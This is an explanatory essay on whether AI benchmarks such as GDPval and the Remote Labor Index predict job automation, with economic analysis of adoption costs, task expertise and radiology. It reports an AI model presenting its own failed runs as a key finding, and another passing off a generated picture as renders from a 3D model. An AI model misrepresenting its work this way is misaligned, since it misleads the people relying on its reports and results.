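# Do scores on occupational task benchmarks such as GDPval predict job automation?

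## What does GDPval test, and what does OpenAI claim for it?

GDPval is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems used to compare AI models. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released it in September 2025 to measure how well models do the office work of 44 occupations, from lawyers to shipping clerks. Graders from each occupation compare a model's work with a professional's and say which is better, without knowing which is which. In April 2026 OpenAI reported that its best model had matched or beaten the professional in about 85% of these comparisons. Whether we can infer from this figure how much work, or how many workers, AI could replace depends first on what the 85% measures.

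### Tasks, jobs and occupations

GDPval measures performance on tasks. A task is one piece of work with a definable result, such as drafting a contract or reconciling a month's accounts. A job is the bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do, and an occupation is a category of jobs, such as lawyer or pharmacist. The standard US catalogue is O*NET, a Department of Labor database that lists each occupation's tasks and rates them by relevance, importance and frequency.

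Automation means that AI does a task a person would otherwise do, while augmentation means that AI helps a person who still does the task. Displacement occurs when automation reduces employment or hiring for some group of workers. Automation may or may not cause displacement. A law firm whose software drafts its contracts can dismiss junior lawyers or stop hiring them, but it can also use the same software to take on more clients, charge less, or give its existing lawyers more time to negotiate.

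### How OpenAI built the test

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, among them manufacturing, health care, finance and government. From each sector they took the five predominantly digital occupations with the largest total wages. Retail trade had only four, so the total is 44. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o label each O*NET task as digital or not, weighted the tasks by their O*NET ratings, and counted an occupation as predominantly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total weight. Workers in the 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

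The 60% rule lets in some occupations that few people would call desk jobs. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, lists registered nurses, concierges, recreation workers and supervisors of police. GDPval covers only the part of their work that produces a file, so it can test a nurse's written care plan but not the hands-on care of patients.

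OpenAI then recruited professionals to write the tasks. They needed at least four years of experience in the occupation, and averaged 14. OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable, which is the finished product that answers the request. Other professionals reviewed every task at least three times and sent it back for revision where it fell short. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. OpenAI has published 220 of them, five per occupation, as a "gold subset", and the paper's scores come from those.

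GDPval's gold subset touches 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues count, or 14%. Every occupation supplies five tasks, so concierges weigh as much in the result as software developers, even though there are far more developers. A GDPval score is therefore a share of comparisons on a hand-picked set of tasks, and it doesn't estimate the share of anyone's working hours that AI could take over.

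### One task, from request to verdict

A 2026 conference poster by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, also titled *GDPval*, reproduces one request in full. It comes from a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii, whose team books stays on the property for new and prospective members who are buying or building a house. The concierge asks for a standard operating procedure, as a PDF, that takes the team through a booking step by step. It should include screenshots and professional branding, and work both in print and on screen. The steps and screenshots are supplied in two separate Word files.

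The professional who wrote the request also made the PDF. The model gets the request and the two files and makes its own version, with no chance to ask questions or submit a second draft. Another professional from the occupation then reads the request, the files and both PDFs, which are unlabelled, ranks the PDFs and writes down the reasons. The model's PDF is rated better than, as good as, or worse than the professional's.

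Someone had already worked out the booking steps and taken the screenshots before the task began. The task is to turn the notes into a clean document. People do get asked to do this at work, but a model can finish it using only the files.

Each comparison took graders more than an hour on average. For the 2025 results, each model attempted every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, giving nine verdicts per task. The share of "better" and "as good as" verdicts is the win-or-tie rate, which is OpenAI's headline figure. Since ties count in the model's favor, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score somewhat above 50%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, by default shows a stricter rate that counts only wins.

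Graders often disagree. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 0, ½ or 1 and defined the agreement between two graders as one minus the distance between their scores. Agreement averaged 71%, compared with the 50% expected if both graders chose between "better" and "worse" by tossing coins. Random disagreement mostly averages out over nearly 2,000 verdicts per model, but tastes that graders share still affect the results. The blinding was also imperfect, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. OpenAI also offers an automated grader, which has 66% agreement with the human graders, but does not treat it as a substitute for them.

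### The scores, and a rating that looks like a score

In 2025 the models fell short of the professionals. Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, scored highest, at 47.6%. CoinGeek reported 38.8% for GPT-5, and BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans in a wide range*, a reprint of a TechCrunch story, gave 13.7% for the older GPT-4o. The top model had reached roughly 74% by the time of the 2026 poster. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, its April 2026 launch announcement, gives the next figures.

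| Model | Scores published | Win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | September 2025 | 13.7% |
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

GPT-4o lost about six in seven comparisons, while GPT-5.5, released about two years later, lost about one in seven. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI sells for harder questions, scored 82.3%, below the standard model, so small differences between top scores probably mean little.

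The 84.9% is the last win-or-tie rate in OpenAI's launch announcements up to September 2026. The tables in that month's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, contain no GDPval result. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) called this an odd omission. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by performance at economically valuable work, but its president announced the AGI era without reporting a result from the company's own test of such work.

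In between, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) reported a score of 1,747.8 on "GDPval-AA v2", which is easy to mistake for a newer GDPval score. GDPval-AA is a separate test that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs on OpenAI's tasks. Models work with a web browser and a command line, and their deliverables are judged against each other. The result is an Elo rating, as in chess, where only the differences between ratings are meaningful. GPT-5.5 scored 1,493.7 in the same table. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 254 points means that GPT-5.6 would win about 81% of head-to-head contests with GPT-5.5, but it doesn't show how often either model beats a professional.

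The scale's reference point has also changed. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, Artificial Analysis used a single AI model as the judge in its first version, then reset the scale in June 2026 so that human experts' work scored about 1,000. The current edition, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, instead fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600. Claude Opus 5.5 led it in November 2026 with 1,866. Even scores on the scale anchored to human experts can't be converted into OpenAI's results. GPT-5.5's 494-point lead over the experts would imply that it beats them about 94% of the time, well above the 84.9% in OpenAI's own comparisons.

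### What a score is worth in hours

OpenAI's announcement described the models as roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than the experts. As OpenAI notes there, this counts only the model's running time and the bill for it. Somebody still has to check the output, and do the task over if it is bad. Patwardhan and colleagues work out how much of the advantage survives if a professional tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task unaided when it disappoints. The expected time is

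$$T_1 = M_T + R_T + (1 - w)\,H_T$$

where $M_T$ is the model's running time, $R_T$ the time for the review, $H_T$ the time the professional needs without AI, and $w$ the chance that the model's work is good enough. The speedup is $H_T / T_1$.

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, reviewing its output took 109, and a professional working unaided took 404. With $w$ at 39.0%, the professional has a 61% chance of having to do the task anyway, which adds an average of about 246 minutes. The total is about 360 minutes, a speedup of 1.12, although the model alone is about 90 times as fast as the professional. (Elsewhere the paper gives a mean of 9.5 hours for the same 220 tasks, which would raise the speedup to about 1.24.) The improvement in cost is slightly larger, at 1.18. GPT-4o's speedup was 0.87, meaning professionals would have finished sooner without it. The break-even $w$ is about 28%,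 where the time saved equals the time spent on review.

The same formula gives a rough speedup for the 2026 scores if the model's time and the review time stay as they were for GPT-5, which may not be true. With a $w$ of 84.9%, the expected rework is 61 minutes and the speedup is about 2.3. A perfect score would give a speedup of about 3.6, the maximum under these assumptions, because the professional would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each deliverable.

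So the formula measures augmentation, because it keeps a professional on every task. An employer can get past 3.6 only by speeding up the review or skipping it. Skipping it means accepting the errors, and the formula doesn't account for errors that are rare but very expensive, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge.

The paper defines $w$ as how often graders rate the model's work better than the human's, which would exclude ties. But the 39.0% it lists for GPT-5 matches the model's win-or-tie rate, so ties evidently count as successes. Counting only wins would make the savings smaller. However, work that loses to a strong professional's may still be useful, and graders found many of GPT-5's losing deliverables usable. Graders' preferences are therefore a rough measure that can overstate or understate how often the model's work is good enough.

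### What OpenAI claims, and how others took it

OpenAI's central claim for GDPval is that testing AI's capabilities directly lets people assess its economic relevance before it is widely adopted. Economists usually gauge the effects of AI from adoption, usage and growth figures. Patwardhan and colleagues call these lagging indicators, because electricity, airplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. In Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), Tejal Patwardhan, who led the work, also described the test as a way to track progress towards AGI.

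OpenAI does not claim that a GDPval score forecasts job losses. In its announcement, it says that it expects AI to change the job market and that models can already take on some repetitive, well-specified tasks, but that a typical job involves more than any written list of tasks could capture. Aaron Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, told TechCrunch that people in these occupations could use the models to offload some of their work and do more valuable things, which is a prediction of augmentation. The paper also excludes manual work and tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software, or communication between people. The abstract of Patwardhan and colleagues' 2026 conference version of *GDPval* uses the phrase "knowledge-work tasks", where the first version had only "tasks".

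In December 2026 OpenAI tested part of the early-indicator claim. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), by Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar, examined whether business customers' departments turned to the most capable models faster where those models had improved more on GDPval. They did, somewhat. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives the correlation between GPT-5.6's gains and the growth in usage as 0.34 across 19 departments. Mokski and Sarkar say that benchmarks leave out some of what drives usage. A correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation, and with 19 data points, one that large would turn up by chance about one time in seven. It also concerns usage, which comes well before any effect on employment.

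Outsiders mostly welcomed the test. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* called it "the first serious attempt" to find out whether AI can do the work that keeps the economy running. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), who made a rival benchmark, later objected in *GDPx* that it is a mistake to build a general-purpose benchmark on shares of GDP or on O*NET occupations, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors. That may be right for predicting where the most capable models will earn money, but GDPval's breadth is its main attraction for anyone interested in jobs.

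The more damaging objection is that graders may have rewarded neat layout even where the content was no better. The Decoder, a news site, suggested this after noticing that Claude Opus 4.1 won 45% to 48% of comparisons on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides but did far worse on plain text. The GDPval paper partly answers the objection. It treats style, format and aesthetics as part of the quality of professional work, and it cautions that the plain-text tasks come from different occupations and differ in kind, so the gap between file types may not be due to appearance. It also reports that models lost most often because they failed to follow instructions.

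The paper's other results tend to support The Decoder's view, though. A prompt that made GPT-5 check its layout, but gave it no information about the work itself, raised its win rate by five percentage points. Claude Opus 4.1, which the paper says stood out for appearance, also finished almost nine points ahead of GPT-5, which it says stood out for accuracy.

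## Why do the same models do worse on work closer to a real job?

Human judges rated GPT-5.5's work at least as good as a professional's in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons, but in 6.3% of projects on the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a test made up of whole freelance projects. Taken at face value, the first score suggests that AI could take over most office work, and the second that it could take over very little.

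### Freelance projects as a test

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built the RLI with the data company Scale AI. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe buying finished work from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, for an average of $41 a sample. They added projects from elsewhere, for a total of 240. The professionals reported that the projects took an average of 28.9 hours and cost an average of $633. A few very large projects raise those averages, and the medians are 11.5 hours and $200. The whole set is worth about $144,000.

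Each project consists of a brief, the files needed to carry it out, and the professional's finished work. One brief is for a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, timed to a recorded voice-over. Another is for a browser game in which falling objects merge, with music, touch controls and a total size under 5 MB. In a third, the client supplies a scanned floor plan and some photos, and wants three bathroom designs, six furniture layouts and a set of technical drawings.

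For each project, three evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best AI agent (a system that carries out many steps on its own, using software tools) was Manus, which completed 2.5% of the projects, or six projects worth $1,720 in total. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in July 2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%. Fable 5's score was first published as 16.1% because evaluators had covered only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The leaderboard in Scale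 Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* also lists Fable 5 first, at 15.8%. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may well do better.

Some of the rise comes from giving the agents more resources. The 2025 agents could spend up to $30 on computing per project and spent $2.34 on average. The agents tested in July 2026 had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticized each draft until it accepted one or the budget ran out. The cap was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. The median project cost $200 with a human, so an agent that needed the full $150 would cost three-quarters as much, whereas OpenAI described a hundredfold cost advantage for GDPval.

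### What explains the gap

The two tests differ in several ways at once.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 220 tasks from 44 occupations | 240 projects from 23 Upwork categories |
| Average time for a professional | 7 to 9.5 hours, depending on the estimate | 28.9 hours |
| Time per judgment | Over an hour | 11 minutes |
| Do graders know which work is the AI's? | No | Yes |
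| Do ties count for the AI? | Yes | Yes |
| Contact with clients or colleagues | Left out | Left out |

RLI projects take a professional about three or four times as long as GDPval tasks on average, but that difference doesn't explain the drop from 85% to 6%. When the Center for AI Safety grouped RLI projects by how long they had taken a human, the models' success rates were flat or rose slightly with length. In coding, work that takes people longer does tend to be harder for AI. That pattern disappears across the RLI's mix of work because models fail at some tasks that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing a piece of music, and take minutes to make some digital art that takes a person hours. GPT-5.5 completed only about 15 projects, so a mild decline with length could go undetected, but not one steep enough to explain the drop.

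RLI's acceptance standard, as worded, is arguably more lenient than GDPval's, though it sounds stricter. An AI deliverable passes if it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's and isn't so much worse in quality that a client would refuse it. A slightly less polished deliverable can therefore pass on RLI when it would lose on GDPval. Evaluators also excuse minor flaws in the AI's work if the human version has similar ones.

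The RLI's procedure is stricter on the AI than its wording suggests. Evaluators know which deliverable is the AI's, are trained to spot typical AI mistakes, and can stop as soon as they find a fatal flaw. In the 2025 round, Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every success but checked only a sample of 50 comparisons for work that had been wrongly failed. They found none, so the rate of wrong failures is probably no more than 5.8%. Adding the full 5.8 percentage points to GPT-5.5's score would bring it to about 12%.

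Most of the 2025 failures were obvious. About 36% of the deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. One agent submitted an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, which a blind grader would also have rejected. The grading standard probably matters more with the newest models. Fable 5's redesign of an engagement ring, for example, looks convincing until someone examines the prongs that hold the stone.

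The kind of work explains more of the gap. The biggest RLI categories include video, computer-aided design, graphic design, games, audio and architecture. GDPval has some tasks of this sort, but Mazeika and colleagues classify most of it as research, writing or software. They also left content writing and related categories out of the RLI, reasoning that AI could already do many such projects and including them would reveal little. That is a sensible way to keep the test difficult, but it means that 6.3% is not an estimate of the share of freelance work GPT-5.5 can do, because some of the work it does best is missing. The few successes of the 2025 agents are consistent with this explanation. They were mostly sound effects, logos and advertisements, written reports, data collection and interactive charts, which a model can produce by generating a file or writing code.

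Much of the remaining work has to be done and checked in specialized software. GPT-5 scored 0.8% on the RLI when it used a screen and mouse and 1.7% when it typed commands, a difference of only two projects. GPT-5.5's attempt at the bathroom design is stronger evidence. The client asked for a 3D model and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture that didn't come from it.

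An AI judge that the Center for AI Safety built as a substitute for human evaluators has the same weakness. The Center tuned it to match human verdicts on earlier models, and it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the humans did. It ranked the models well but overrated the new ones, which the Center attributes to the judge's trouble operating the programs in which the faults would show. Human graders can open the files, but the result still adds some weight to the worry that GDPval rewards work for looking finished, since models seem to be improving the appearance of their work faster than its substance.

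The kind of work and the software it requires best explain the gap. Their effects are hard to separate because a 3D model is an unfamiliar kind of product that has to be made in an unfamiliar program. Scoring documents and 3D models under the same rules would show how much of the gap the other differences explain.

Missing coordination can't explain the lower scores, because the RLI leaves out work that needs contact with the client or a team, just as GDPval does. Mazeika and colleagues excluded tutoring, customer service and project management, made sure that each brief contained everything needed, and told the agents not to ask questions. RLI projects are closer to a real job than GDPval tasks in that they are larger and had a price.

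### Context, blame and other people

In most jobs, a large part of the work is finding out what the task is. GDPval's prompts specify the task, and OpenAI tested how much that matters by cutting them to 42% of their original length. Patwardhan and colleagues report that performance got worse. The decline is unsurprising, and it is hard to say how much of it comes from a weakness of the model, because the professionals whose work served as the comparison had written the full prompts themselves. Given a shortened version of someone else's prompt, they would also have done worse, or would have asked a colleague.

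GDPval's headline score also treats all failures alike. A slide deck with clumsy formatting and a dangerous piece of medical advice each count as one loss. The GDPval paper breaks down GPT-5's failures by severity. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic". GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons. If the ratings are typical of all those losses, more than one attempt in six was bad or catastrophic, and roughly one in 55 was catastrophic.

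Newer models lose far less often, but a win-or-tie rate of 84.9% doesn't measure how serious the errors are in the other 15%. At work, unlike on a benchmark, the client, the firm, or the professional who signed the document suffers the consequences of those errors, and none of them can hold the model liable. A firm that faces even a small chance of a catastrophic error has a reason to keep paying someone to check the model's work.

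Coordination is the least measured of the three. Neither GDPval nor the RLI includes work like persuading a reluctant patient, as a nurse might, or settling a dispute between two departments, as a manager might, so the scores don't show whether models do it well or badly.

### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Epoch AI came closer to testing models as employees by giving them its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers and the design of research projects. Each model got about as much background as a new hire would, plus its own workspace and Google account, where it had to find what it needed. It had one attempt and no human help.

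Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest in October 2026, with an average of 65%. The score is the share of items met on a rubric that lists what Epoch expects from an employee's work. Meeting about two-thirds of the items doesn't mean a model is two-thirds of the way to automating the work, because the items it meets may be the easy ones. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every deliverable if a person had submitted it.

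Astra's attempt at a pilot experiment shows that a result can earn a good partial score and still be useless. Astra set the token budget (the limit on how much text a model can produce) too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models can do. Someone who knew the work would have had to notice the mistake, and the experiment would then have had to be rerun. When Fable 5.1 designed a chart, it had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but still included so much information that the chart was hard to read.

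Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* shows a similar gap between partial and complete success. The test has 122 public tasks from professional work, all with checkable outcomes. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a score of 77.4%, but it passes only 45.9% of the tasks. That pass rate is still about three times the best automation rate on the RLI. Newer models may explain part of the difference, but it also fits Epoch's finding that models do better on well-defined tasks, such as coding or data analysis, than on tasks that require judgment.

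Epoch's test used eleven tasks from one research organization, which wrote both the tasks and the standard for judging them, so it can't represent office work in general. Employers also send drafts back to new hires, who use the comments to improve them, but the models had only one try. The test is therefore better evidence of whether Epoch could leave a model alone with a task than of how much time a supervised model would save.

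Hong and colleagues removed one task before these results because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. This is automation in the strict sense, and it happened once most of the charts no longer needed repair. Removing the task also means that Epoch's average, like the RLI's, leaves out work that AI can already do well. A test run in this way can keep producing low scores while people hand over more work to AI.

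In November, Hong (2026) repeated the test with six models, including the two newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and none of them met Epoch's standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

### Most work has no test

All these benchmarks together cover only a small part of the economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* used an AI model to match problems from 29 of them to the tasks in O*NET, and counted a task as covered if at least five problems matched it. By that measure, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%, and 208 of 923 occupations have at least one covered task. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

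Mercor sells data for evaluating AI models, so it has a commercial interest in finding gaps. Its method also makes the gaps look larger. Mercor acknowledges that its list of 29 benchmarks is incomplete, and the list leaves out benchmarks that the best models have already mastered, which removes some of the work that AI does well. Many of the uncovered hours must also be physical work, which tests built on digital files can't cover.

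Among tasks that AI could plausibly help with, benchmarks are more likely to cover those in occupations with large total wages. They cover lawyers' tasks well but include hardly any done by legal secretaries and court clerks, whose work is similarly exposed to AI. GDPval has the same skew because it chose its occupations by total wages. If AI displaces clerical workers first, the benchmarks will mostly have tested the work of other occupations.

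## When AI can do a job's tasks, what decides whether the job goes?

An employer who likes a model's work may still keep the worker. Adapting the model to the firm and checking its output may cost more than the wages saved. The job probably includes other tasks that the model can't do, and the firm may have to reorganize before it gains much. Economists have studied each of these obstacles and disagree mainly about how long they will last.

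### Is the model cheaper than the worker?

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), a theoretical paper, reduces the choice to a comparison of costs. For a task that takes a person one hour, a firm uses AI if

$$\frac{p\,k}{\gamma} + w\,v \le w$$

where $w$ is the hourly wage, $k$ the computing the task requires (including retries), $\gamma$ the efficiency of the AI, $p$ the price of computing, and $v$ the hours a person spends on review and correction. Cheaper computing makes more tasks worth automating, but review time still caps the saving, as it does in OpenAI's formula.

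The inequality leaves out the one-off cost of fitting an AI system to a particular firm. Neil Thompson's research group, MIT FutureTech, estimated that cost for computer vision, the branch of AI that recognizes things in images, in *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024). The researchers identified 414 tasks in US businesses that a computer vision system might do. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate the system would have to be, estimated the cost of building and running a system that accurate for five years, and compared the total with the wages for the task.

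"Beyond AI Exposure" gives the example of a bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year. Bakers spend about 6% of their time checking whether ingredients have spoiled, so a camera that did this perfectly would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost. Across all the tasks exposed to computer vision, automation was worthwhile for only 23% of the wages paid for them.

The main obstacle was scale. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, by members of the same group, reports that even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. If vendors sold each system to a whole industry at competitive prices, the share worth automating would rise to as much as 88%.

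The group's newer study also lets firms automate part of a task. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, estimate that automation is worthwhile for 10.8% of exposed vision pay if every firm needs its own system. Most of that is partial automation, where people handle what the system can't. If one system serves the whole economy, the figure is 99.6%. (Even that comes to less than 4% of all US pay, because few tasks depend on vision.)

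Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation will often be the long-run outcome, because the last few points of accuracy are expensive. Their economy-wide result doesn't fit that conclusion well. When enough users share the cost, the extra accuracy is worth buying, and full automation accounts for 95.8% of exposed pay.

Language models are closer to the shared case because developers sell the same model to everyone, but each firm still has to connect it to its own files and procedures. Anthropic (2025) found that businesses used its models more for the tasks that cost more. Typical computing and mathematical tasks cost over 50% more than sales tasks, yet dominated usage. So model costs don't seem to determine what these customers automate. But the data cover only firms that had already signed up, so they can't show how many others decided against it because of the setup costs.

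### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024, used the 23% to estimate AI's effect on the whole economy. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, by which the overall productivity gain equals the share of tasks affected times the average cost saving on them:

$$0.199 \times 0.23 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

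Earlier researchers had rated 19.9% of tasks as exposed to AI. If 23% of those are worth automating, AI affects 4.6% of all tasks. Acemoglu uses an average saving of 14.4% on these tasks, which comes from experiments with AI assistants and is scaled down because wages are only part of a firm's costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of about 0.66% in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labor and capital) over ten years. He lowers this further because he expects smaller savings on harder tasks. His estimate was still about 0.55% in June 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*).

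The 23% is probably the most outdated input, because it describes vision systems that firms build for themselves. Replacing it with 88% raises the gain to about 2.5%, and automating every exposed task raises it to 2.9%. A much larger gain would therefore require more exposed tasks or bigger savings.

Both are plausible. The exposure ratings date from 2023, and models have improved quickly since then. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks, counting it as a success even if it was only minimally sufficient. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% in late 2025. They project a rate of 88% to 97% on most text tasks by 2030 if the trend continues.

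The savings come from early trials of chat assistants, before agents could do long tasks. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's calculation also ignores some of the ways AI could raise output. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applied his framework to more recent estimates and arrived at a 1.5% gain by 2035. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, reports that the economist Jason Furman now accepts that AI is already raising aggregate productivity figures.

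A small productivity gain can come with large losses for workers. If AI does a task only slightly more cheaply than a person, the firm saves little, but the person still loses the work. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call technologies like this "so-so technologies".

### What happens to the tasks that remain

David Autor, another MIT economist, studies what automation does to the rest of a job. Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* (2025) compares two kinds of clerk whose routine tasks computers took over. Between 1980 and 2018, accounting clerks' pay rose 39% after inflation, while their employment fell 32%. Inventory clerks' pay fell 13%, but their employment grew 175%.

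Their explanation is that everyone in an occupation has to be able to do all of its remaining tasks. Software took over accounting clerks' basic bookkeeping and left them the harder work of resolving discrepancies, which fewer people can do. For inventory clerks, the hard part had been tracking stock and calculating prices. Once scanners and software did that, the job was mostly counting and shelving, so many more people qualified and pay fell. Computers took over routine tasks in both occupations, but only for inventory clerks were those the tasks that required the most expertise.

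Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They measured the expertise a task requires by how rare and specialized the words in its description are, then compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018. Removing inexpert tasks was associated with higher wages and lower employment, while removing expert tasks was associated with lower wages and higher employment. Separately from this change in expertise, occupations that lost tasks overall tended to shrink.

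The evidence on wages is easier to interpret than the evidence on employment. As Autor and Thompson acknowledge, the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because each clerk could do more and firms needed a limited amount of accounting. Either way, a test of whether AI can do a set of tasks isn't enough to predict even whether employment will rise or fall. We also need to know which tasks are left and how much expertise they require.

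### When one weak task spoils the rest

*O-Ring Automation* (2026), by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, assumes that the quality of a job's output is the product of how well each task is done, so one badly done task ruins the result. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Suppose a report requires five tasks, and a worker who divides the day equally among them does each at quality 1. If AI takes over one task, the worker can spend 25% more time on each of the other four. If quality rises in proportion to time, the quality of the whole report becomes

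$$q \times 1.25^4 \approx 2.44\,q$$

where $q$ is the quality of the AI's part. The report gets better as long as $q$ is above about 0.41. At a $q$ of 1, the worker's day produces more than twice as much value, and the worker's pay may rise. At 0.1, the report is worth a quarter of what it was.

Adding up the tasks AI can do would count this job as 20% automated, though the worker may have become more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb argue that exposure measures built this way overstate displacement. But in their model, automating one task also changes the value of automating the others, so a firm may keep its staff through years of better AI, then automate a group of tasks at once and suddenly cut jobs. And if customers don't want more or better reports, a firm with more productive workers may employ fewer of them.

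In *Power and Prediction* (2022), Gans, Goldfarb and Ajay Agrawal argue that the large gains come only when firms redesign whole systems around a new technology. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little, because the building was still laid out around the shafts and belts that had carried the engine's power. The large gains came decades later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the floor to suit the flow of work. By this argument, adding an AI model to one step of an existing process will bring only small gains. A redesign could also eliminate jobs whose tasks AI cannot do, because the new process no longer requires those tasks.

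### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. AI soon did well on narrow tests. In 2017 Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford reported that their CheXNet system detected pneumonia in chest X-rays better than four radiologists did on average. CheXNet had an F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, of 0.435, compared with the radiologists' average of 0.387.

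Ten years after the forecast, radiologists are in short supply. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that the US has more than 500 approved AI imaging products, and that some hospitals and imaging centers have had backlogs of over a month. Deena Mousa (2025), in the magazine *Works in Progress*, put radiologists' average income at $520,000, about 48% more than in 2015. Training programs offered a record 1,208 places in 2025.

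This is partly because radiologists do more than read images. They also check findings against the patient's history, decide how urgent they are, talk to patients and other doctors, and sign the report. Mousa cites a study in which image interpretation took up only 36% of radiologists' time. Demand for scans also grew. An aging population needs more of them, and doctors ordered more when hospitals switched from film to digital images in the early 2000s, which made reading faster.

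Radiologists also had trouble working with AI. In an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023), radiologists who saw an AI system's predictions did no better on average than without them, even though the system was more accurate than most of them. They gave its predictions too little weight. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can correct this, it is usually best to assign each case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. This is evidence against the common assumption that a person assisted by AI will do better than either would alone.

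Radiology shows that employment in a job can rise even when AI scores highly on the job's best-known task. It is weaker evidence about other office jobs, because few of them have a growing backlog of patients or a licensing rule that a person must give the final signature. Copywriters, for example, have neither. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that his prediction had been only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

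### The case for slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) against forecasting economic effects from benchmarks. They distinguish advances in AI methods from building useful products and from adoption, which depends on how fast people and institutions change. Benchmarks measure advances in methods, which don't make a hospital rewrite its procedures or an insurer accept a new kind of risk.

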